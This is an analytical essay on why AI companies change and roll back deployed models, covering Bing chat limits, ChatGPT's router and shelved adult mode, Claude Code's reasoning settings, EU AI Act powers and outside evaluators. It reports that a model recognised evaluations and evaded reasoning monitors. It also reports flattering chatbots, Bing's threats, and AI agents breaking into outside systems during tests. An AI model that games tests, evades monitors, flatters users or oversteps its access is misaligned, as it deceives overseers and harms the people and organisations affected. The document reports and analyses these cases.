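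The tests may also be losing some of their value. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better in the test than in normal use. thezvi takes this view and considers an unchanged score a sign that behavior is getting worse. OpenAI based its September decision on a model's poor test results, and a later model with the same faults might be harder to catch.

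## Reversals driven by cost, speed and competition

A model's running cost, its response time and the number of users it loses to rivals appear mainly in the company's own data, unlike protests, lawsuits and government orders, which mostly happen in public. Managers can act on this data and change a model that nobody has complained about, and outsiders may learn of the change only from a line in the release notes.

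Cost, speed and competition are connected. Reasoning models use more time on expensive chips than fast models do. Free users pay nothing and monthly subscribers pay a fixed price up to a usage limit, so the company bears most of the extra cost. Users also have to wait longer, and may close the app without complaining, which Hirschman would call exit without voice. This hurts the company more when a rival's chatbot is good enough to switch to.

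### Microsoft's limits on Bing chat

Embarrassment led Microsoft to restrict its Bing chatbot, but commercial interest gave the company a reason to relax the restriction. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of the chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, inside its search engine. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall that in long conversations it made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

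After the preview's first week, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of blog posts for testers, that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies that were unhelpful or not in its "designed tone". The company thought that very long sessions confused the model.

On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to 5 turns and each day to 50, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It justified the limits with data showing that the vast majority of testers found what they wanted within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures describe people who were looking something up, but Microsoft had noticed in the first week that others were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", and those people lost much more. The session limit also applied regardless of subject, so it ended harmless conversations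 about holiday plans too, at a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen problems.

Testers complained on social media and asked for longer chats. Within days Microsoft replied that it had acted on a handful of cases, and it began to raise the limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes Microsoft's promise to bring back longer chats "responsibly". Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), Digital Trends (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* report the later increases.

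| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |

In about a month, Microsoft had tripled both limits, allowing sessions of up to 15 turns, the length at which it had first reported problems. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, attributed the 8 March increase to engineers' "steady progress" on quality, which he said gave the company confidence to go further. He gave no figure for how often long chats still went wrong. Raising the limit gradually was still sensible, because engineers could see how chats went at each new length before allowing the next.

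Microsoft and its testers both wanted looser limits. Bing was far behind Google in search, and a chatbot that people enjoyed talking to was a rare chance to catch up. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported the 8 March increase alongside the news that Bing had reached 100 million daily active users, and gave the chatbot much of the credit. So Microsoft would probably have relaxed the limits even without the testers' complaints, though these may have sped up the decision.

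Long chats are also expensive, because a model normally has to reprocess the whole conversation for each reply. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a 5-turn session means processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 portions, and a 15-turn session means processing 120. The longer session therefore takes eight times the work, unless the company saves and reuses earlier processing (caching). The limits must have saved Microsoft some money. But Microsoft did not give cost as a reason, and a company trying mainly to save money would be unlikely to have raised the limits five times in a month.

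### "Code Orange" and the promise of erotica

In October 2025 Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. According to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

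OpenAI faced real competition. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'* reports that Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, a rise of 44%. But eWeek links that growth to Nano Banana, an image generator that Google released in August, and people who came to Gemini to make pictures had not necessarily found ChatGPT cold. A fall in a company's share of users shows a problem but not its cause, so OpenAI's managers may have blamed the safer model for losses it didn't cause.

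In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions. Verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations, which OpenAI had barred developers from offering since 2021. Hill and Valentino-DeVries present the announcement as an attempt to accommodate people who had found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o. They don't say whether it came before or after the Code Orange message, so it's unclear whether the 5% goal influenced it. The announcement and the message were both responses to the complaint that the safer model was less appealing.

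OpenAI had reason to doubt that more daily use was good for people. The company and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT every day. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely people may use it more, but it means that a rise in daily users is weak evidence that people are better off.

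OpenAI's own measurements also suggest that "mitigate" was optimistic. After GPT-5's release, its safety team analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Erotic conversation might affect the second group most. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica affected users' wellbeing, but it had already announced the feature.

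#### What became of the promise

OpenAI first needed a way to keep children out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 20 January 2026 the company began using a model to predict which accounts belonged to people under 18, based on signs such as the time of day they were active. Adults whom the model misjudged could prove their age with a selfie. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had already given OpenAI a strong reason to build this safeguard, and its plan to loosen another safeguard gave it an additional one.

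The erotic feature, which the press called "adult mode", was due in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI delayed it twice and in late March put it on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), following a report in the Financial Times, attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisers. One adviser had warned that the company could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026).

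OpenAI gave two calmer explanations for its retreat. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot reports that it was refocusing on other products, the reason it had given for shutting down the Sora video app that same week. That reason fits Sora better, because video takes enormous computing power, while erotic text takes about as much as any other text, and OpenAI had already built much of the age check. Moderating the conversations would still have taken staff and attention, but the objections probably mattered more.

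Competition therefore seems to have pushed OpenAI first toward allowing erotica and then away from it. In October 2025 the company was competing for people's daily attention, and erotica was one way to attract it. By March, Tech Newsday writes, it was prioritizing its core products because of competition from Anthropic and Google. A sexual chatbot was at best a distraction from that effort. The investors' objections are a clearer example of commercial pressure in favor of a restriction than anything known about Replika's investors.

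Withdrawing adult mode was also much easier for OpenAI than removing erotic roleplay had been for Luka, because nobody had used the feature, paid for it or built a relationship around it. On 6 September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI still had no launch date for adult mode and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotic content still applied.

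### The end of the router for free users

At the start of December 2025, Altman raised the alert level at OpenAI to "code red". Gizmodo reports that in a leaked memo he promised faster and more reliable answers, more personalization and a chatbot that could answer a wider range of questions. On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, a plan that costs about $5 a month. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they picked "Thinking" from a menu.

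OpenAI had launched this router with GPT-5 only four months earlier, when a fault in it added to the anger over GPT-4o. In a short note at the end of its GPT-5.2 announcement, the company said it was removing the router for hundreds of millions of people "to maximize choice". That is an odd way to describe taking away an automatic option, although the change did stop the router from sending people to a slow model they hadn't asked for.

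The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on a WIRED report, explains the rollback with an unnamed source's claim that the router had reduced the number of daily active users. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

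#### How a few slow answers raise the total cost

The router was also expensive. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of an answer, so suppose that one from the fast model costs 1 unit and one from the reasoning model costs 10. The total for 1,000 messages depends on how many go to the reasoning model:

- 10 messages (1%): 990 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 1,090 units
- 70 messages (7%): 930 × 1 + 70 × 10 = 1,630 units

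Sending another 6% of messages to the slower model raises the cost by half. In general, if a share *s* of messages goes to a model that costs *k* times as much, the average cost per message is 1 + *s*(*k* − 1) times that of the cheaper model, so a small share adds more to the cost when the price difference is larger.

The 1% and 7% are close to the figures for free users that Willison quotes from Altman, but Altman was counting users, not messages, and people who use a reasoning model don't use it for everything. If they send it one message in four, and everybody sends the same number of messages, its share of messages rises from 0.25% to 1.75%. The total cost then rises by about 13% if a reasoning answer costs 10 times as much as a fast one, and by about 41% if it costs 30 times as much. Either increase would be a serious expense for a service with hundreds of millions of free users. OpenAI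 began testing ads on the free and Go plans only in February 2026, so until then most of those users brought in no money.

The same applies to the average wait. If a fast answer takes 5 seconds and a slow one takes 2 minutes, raising the share of slow answers from 1% to 7% roughly doubles the average wait, from 6 seconds to 13. Most people would notice no difference. The effect on use would come from the few who asked what they thought was a simple question and then waited two minutes.

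#### Whose preference it was

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a way to save money, and says OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not to check which model they had. OpenAI had good evidence that they wouldn't, since few free users had picked a reasoning model when they had to choose it themselves.

Outsiders can't tell how much cost mattered, because all the motives favored the same decision. Many users seemed to want faster answers, which would also increase daily use and cost OpenAI less. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, perhaps because it was willing to pay for reasoning when customers were paying too, or because those customers were more willing to wait. The claim about daily users also rests on one anonymous source, though it's plausible because OpenAI had set a goal for that number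 two months earlier.

Users' preference for speed justifies the reversal less than it seems to. People notice a delay immediately, but if the fast model gives a wrong answer about a tax rule, they may find out months later or never. They also don't see the better answer they would have got by waiting. OpenAI had met a similar problem in April, when users rated flattering answers highly because flattery was easier to recognize than a mistake. Free users and OpenAI both preferred the faster model, but the users didn't know how much answer quality they were losing.

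The Decoder and Gizmodo both report that removing the router for free users also ended their safety routing of sensitive conversations, which OpenAI had introduced in September. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests. That may well be true, but neither report gives the more useful comparison, which is with the model that would otherwise have answered a distressed user.

The subscribers who complained most about safety routing failed to get it removed in September. In December, a change aimed at speed removed it for free users, a far larger group who had shown much less interest in it, while those subscribers kept it. It is unlikely that OpenAI removed the router in order to weaken this protection. More probably, the company had commercial reasons to switch off the router, which the protection depended on, and judged the new fast model good enough to replace it.

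OpenAI kept adjusting the balance between speed and quality for paying users. It said it cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 because "users prefer faster responses". It had lowered the Extended setting by mistake and restored it after 25 days, but it kept the cuts to Standard and Light. The day before restoring Extended, it had cut Standard slightly further. In March it moved automatic switching for paid plans into a configuration menu.

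The conflict may eventually ease because GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026, can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, so people have something to read while they wait. Starting the answer early doesn't make the thinking cheaper, and free and Go users get Luna, a different model from the one paying users get.

### Claude Code's reasoning effort

Anthropic faced the same trade-off in its programming tool a few months later and reversed its decision after complaints. Its account is unusually detailed, but nearly everything known about the decision comes from the company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarizes the account for software engineers but does not test it independently.

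In February 2026 Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code with reasoning effort set to high. Users soon reported that it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It also went through many tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure a model's work, so it used up more of subscribers' usage limits. Anthropic found in tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the tool.

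Lowering Claude Code's default effort to medium seemed to suit both Anthropic and its customers. Users had complained about delays, medium effort would make their limits last longer, and Anthropic would spend less on computing for people who paid a flat monthly fee. Then users began to report that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, saying users had told it they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

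The users who complained in March may have been different people from those who complained in February, or the same people may have disliked both problems and learned which was worse only after trying the alternative. Anthropic doesn't say which. Either way, the first complaints could only be about the model thinking too long, because nobody had yet experienced it thinking too little.

Programmers were also paying customers with other coding tools to choose from, and they were better placed than ChatGPT's free users to notice the loss. A program that doesn't run is hard to overlook, and someone who uses the tool all day can compare this week's work with last week's. ChatGPT's free users could rarely check their answers in this way, which probably helps explain why OpenAI's change to the router lasted while Anthropic's lower default didn't.

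Two other changes that spring, which users had also felt as a decline in quality, began as attempts to save time or tokens. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change to make resuming a session after more than an hour's break quicker and cheaper. By then the saved copy of the conversation had expired and the model would have to process everything again, so the change deleted the old reasoning first. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude continued working, but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

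Because of the deletions, saved copies also no longer matched the conversation, so the model had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some users' limits ran out unusually fast. The change was meant to save customers money, but it cost them more and made the product worse. The company fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after introducing it.

The third change was the April instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. Anthropic found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later led it to withdraw the instruction.

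Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is accurate if "model" means the weights, which did not change. But the company knowingly chose a default setting that scored slightly lower on intelligence in its own tests, and customers who open Claude Code get the model and the setting together. None of the three changes is known to have weakened a safeguard. They affected how well the tool worked, and the complaints led Anthropic to use more computing power for its customers. Opus 4.7 now starts at "xhigh", a higher setting than the default Anthropic dropped in March for being too slow.

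On 23 April Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation. It also promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence, after wider testing and a trial period. These steps should help catch faults like the bug and the short-answer instruction, which the earlier tests missed. They would do less to prevent another decision like the one on 4 March, when the tests had detected the loss of intelligence and the company considered it worth accepting.

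## Private and public control over correcting a model

When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort and later restored it, outsiders had a say only as customers. That is the usual arrangement for a model on a company's own servers, and the argument against it runs as follows:

1. A company that hosts a model can put an earlier version back, which nobody can do with a ministry or a court.
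2. Only the company that owns the model can order this.
3. The company answers first to its customers, investors and rivals.
4. Companies therefore tend to correct their models when correction suits those groups.

If this is right, AI has an unusual advantage over older institutions because its operators can undo a bad change almost exactly, but the public has little control over when they do.

### How well the argument holds up

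A company can restore a model whose weights it has kept, but the people who made the bad decision keep their jobs and their incentives. After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, its managers still watched the same daily-use figures, and Altman thought the restored version was also too flattering.

Only the owner's staff can roll back a model, but outsiders can sometimes force them to act. The US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within hours. ChatGPT subscribers asked for GPT-4o by name and got it back, and Replika's existing users got their old companions back. No government in these cases made a company restore a particular earlier version.

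The claim that companies answer first to customers, investors and rivals needs the most qualification, because it fits routine decisions better than emergencies. xAI, Character.AI and Anthropic all gave in to governments or, most likely, to families' lawsuits. But that kind of pressure is occasional, while companies see usage figures every day. A manager choosing between two default settings usually has those figures and no demand from a regulator. Customers and investors also disagree with each other, as they did over erotic conversations in ChatGPT.

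Even if companies follow these interests, they may still correct their models well. When customers suffer from a fault and can see it, as programmers could with Claude Code, the company has good reason to fix it. The incentive is much weaker when customers enjoy the fault, as many enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, or when the fault hurts people who aren't customers.

### Market pressure as accountability

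A defender of private control can reply that market pressure also holds companies accountable, often quickly. OpenAI gave in within days on both the flattering update and the removal of GPT-4o. The Garante, the Italian data protection authority, took 26 months to get from its first order against Replika's owner to a final decision. Customers also don't need to prove that a company broke the law. It's hard to say which law OpenAI broke when GPT-4o praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick", but people could still shame the company into changing the model.

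The speed comparison is a little unfair, because the Garante's first order took effect as soon as Luka received it. The slow part was establishing what Luka had done wrong and what it should pay. A public backlash has no equivalent process, and even campaigners seldom ask for one. Wu found that only 311 of the 27,560 #keep4o posts that made a demand, about 1%, asked for compensation or other specific redress.

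A more serious objection is that some of the people a model harms don't use it. A woman whose photograph Grok had edited, but who had no subscription, couldn't put pressure on xAI by cancelling one. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of organizations that had no part in the tests those agents were running. These people and organizations can complain publicly, but the company doesn't risk losing their business. They usually need a government, a court or a newspaper to make the complaint matter.

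Some people harmed by a chatbot, such as those who become dependent on it, are satisfied customers, so others have to object on their behalf. In January 2025, three advocacy groups sent the Federal Trade Commission a 67-page complaint about Replika, according to an analysis by a contributor to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The groups alleged that Luka, Replika's developer, had designed the app to foster emotional dependence and promoted it with fabricated testimonials. The agency can decide whether to act on such a complaint.

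### Why a few committed users can outweigh many others

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against large ones. Suppose a group would gain *V* in total from some change, and one member would receive a share *F* of that gain but would have to spend *C* to bring the change about. The member has reason to act alone only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. A member's share may be large enough in a small group, but in a large group it is usually tiny, and everyone can leave the work to somebody else.

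In an example with invented numbers, a company wants to retire an old chatbot. Ten thousand devoted users would each lose something they value at $300 a year, or $3 million in total. Ten million other users would each gain $1 if the savings went toward faster service, or $10 million in total. Retirement would leave users $7 million better off overall, but hardly anyone will campaign for $1, so the company would hear almost entirely from people who want to keep the chatbot.

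The #keep4o campaign looks much like this. A few thousand accounts wrote all its posts, yet Wu reports that people had viewed them more than 58 million times by the time of the study. Nobody campaigned for users who were content with GPT-5.

Olson's theory doesn't fit perfectly, though. Ten thousand people is still a large group, and one more post barely changes the chance of success, so a purely self-interested user would leave the posting to others. Olson thought large groups therefore need to reward people for taking part, as a trade union does when it offers insurance only to members. Posting under a hashtag takes very little effort, and the company of others with the same loss may be reward enough.

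The theory also helps explain why the same campaign failed in February 2026. A company that retires a model keeps all the savings, so in Olson's terms it is a group with one member and has the full incentive to act. Devoted users can therefore have more influence than indifferent users and still fail to change the company's decision.

### What a public process adds

Public bodies also yield to small groups with strong interests. American sugar growers have kept import limits in place for decades, although the limits raise sugar prices for everyone. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and the governor vetoed it after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

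CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, pressed the European Commission in April for "significant improvements" to its draft rules on evaluating and fining AI providers. The Commission adopted the final rules in July. This does not prove that lobbying changed the outcome. The millions of people who use AI models have no lobby of comparable strength.

Officials do not necessarily represent everyone who is silent in the market. A public process mainly adds duties for whoever makes the decision. California's governor had to explain his veto, and he argued that the bill focused on the largest models regardless of how risky their use was. Lawmakers could answer that argument and try again. CCIA Europe's submission is public too, so anyone can compare it with the draft and the final text.

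The Commission has more detailed duties when it wants to fine a company under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings in writing, and to supply the documents it relied on, with confidential parts removed. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The court can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to *Recital 169* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

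OpenAI gave reasons for retiring GPT-4o, but it didn't have to, and ChatGPT subscribers couldn't appeal to a body outside the company's control.

However, most of these procedural rights belong to the company. If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, its users would get no hearing under these rules, and someone who lost a companion that way might feel no better treated than someone who lost one to a product decision. One kind of outsider, a business that builds on the model and has filed a complaint about it, can comment before the Commission drops a case.

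Public bodies can also act before a full review. According to Anthropic, the government ordered the immediate suspension of Fable 5 on verbal evidence alone. The Commission can impose interim measures before it opens a case if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a company has broken the law. Some emergency power is probably necessary, but a company under such an order loses sales before it gets a full hearing.

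### What public bodies can order

#### Data protection authorities

European data protection law gives the Garante and its counterparts power over chatbots. According to the IAPP's analysis, the 2023 order against Replika was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. Under the Regulation, authorities can also order a company to comply in a specified way by a specified date, as the Garante did in 2025 when it gave Luka 30 days to fix its age checks and privacy policy.

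If an update introduced unlawful data processing, an authority could perhaps use its power to specify how a company complies and order a return to an older version. But an update that only makes a model more flattering may not break any data rule.

#### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request three things from a provider:

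- steps to comply with the provider's legal duties;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a "systemic" risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

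Article 93 doesn't mention restoring an earlier version of a model, but the Commission might be able to secure a rollback indirectly. It could treat one as a measure to reduce risk, or the company could offer one during talks and the Commission could make the offer binding. Withdrawing a faulty update might also leave the older version as the only one on the market, but the Article refers only to "the model" and doesn't explain whether an update counts as a separate model.

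On paper, the Commission is well equipped to judge whether a rollback would help. The procedural rules, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, let it ask for weights, source code and the same access as a company's employees. It can also require a company to switch off logs that would record its evaluators' activity. Evaluators with that access could compare the old and new versions directly, if the company had kept the old one.

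The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its AI Act powers took effect, fewer than the legal text might suggest (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and outside evaluation, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that a company that calls its own system very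 dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

It is less clear what the Commission can do about a model that isn't on the market yet. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official saying the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models in testing at all, so the companies may challenge the official's interpretation.

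The EU has also given people who don't use a product a way to act against it. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to the authorities or go straight to court, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines, so it may take a while to learn how the ban applies to pictures like Grok's, many of which showed women in bikinis.

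#### American states

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut a model down completely. The milder law that the state passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

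Even a strict audit law would give the state little direct control over which version people use. An auditor checks whether a company has followed its plan and reports any failure, but somebody else has to decide what to do about it.

#### Whether officials should choose the version

None of these laws expressly lets officials require a company to restore a particular earlier version of a model. In practice, officials have instead set conditions for a product's return. Luka had to add age checks before the Garante would let Replika back into Italy, and Fable 5 came back with a new filter after Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department.

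Leaving the choice of version to the company is probably the better default. An official who chose a version would take responsibility for everything else about it, including its coding ability and its answers to medical questions. The case is stronger for a narrow, temporary power to make a company return to its last stable version while it repairs a serious fault. A company could do that within days, and compliance is easier to check than a promise to improve.

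### Proposed remedies and whether companies have kept to them

Notice before retirement is the easiest promise to check, because it only requires comparing two dates. *Anthropic models*, a page in a third-party tracker, records that Anthropic commits to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a released model, four times what OpenAI gave individual subscribers for GPT-4o. Anthropic gave far more for Claude Opus 3, announcing in June 2025 that the model would retire the following January. OpenAI gave developers less notice than it had promised for the last versions of GPT-4o. Neither company's promise can protect users against a government order, and Fable 5's customers got no notice.

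Wu counted 3,203 posts that asked for reasonable notice, time to migrate or an adequate replacement, or 12% of the posts that made a demand.

Wu also recommends that companies disclose major changes while a model is still in service. OpenAI publishes release notes, but it has left out some changes or reported them late. A useful record would list and date every change to the weights, system prompt, router and defaults, so that people could match a change in behavior to a cause. OpenAI already has this information and could publish most of it without helping a competitor much.

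Behavior tests that can block a launch are harder to judge. OpenAI promised them after the flattery episode, then released GPT-5.1 Instant despite lower scores and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor ones. Outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to both models, because it hadn't published a pass mark for either. If a company sets the mark after seeing the score, it can defend any decision. Publishing the mark in advance would easily fix this, although the company might choose one it was sure to pass.

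#### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Outside testers had usually seen a model only shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because problems such as the attack on Hugging Face arise while a company is still developing a model and using it internally.

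The old arrangement also limited what evaluators could publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post (METR, 2026).

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic says that it has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its results. The post also sets out a standard of independence under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

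Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first named evaluator is hard to reconcile with that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie. Accenture is large enough that the fee may not matter much to it, but it also earns money by helping clients use Claude, which gives it a reason not to find that Claude is dangerous.

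OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each group gets the access its assessment needs rather than an employee's general access. For example, a team of six from Apollo has four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

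Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

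That condition makes the treatment of employees important. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn much less from frightened staff.

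Evaluators also can't order a rollback or stop a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They might catch another Hugging Face attack, but they are less likely to show whether a chatbot that millions already use has become too agreeable.

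#### Keeping the weights

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models and of any models it uses heavily inside the company from now on. When it retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use and write a report on it. Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic lists the loss to researchers and possible harm to the models themselves among the drawbacks of retirement.

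Nobody has reported a breach of Anthropic's promise to keep the weights, but outsiders cannot confirm that the files exist. The promise also lasts only as long as the company. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to finding someone to take over the weights if it closes, at least until it is safe to publish them.

A company can keep a model's weights without keeping the model available. The Decoder reports that Anthropic still offers Opus 3 because the model was popular, and that it has made no similar commitment for later ones. Users are most likely to campaign for popular models, but researchers studying a failed model, or a regulator comparing a faulty update with its predecessor, may need one that no users are asking to keep.

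An independent archive could serve researchers and regulators better than a company's goodwill. A national laboratory or a supervised nonprofit could keep secure copies of retired models and run them for approved researchers and regulators. The archive would need money for computers and strong protection against theft, since the weights of a model like Mythos 5 would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments.
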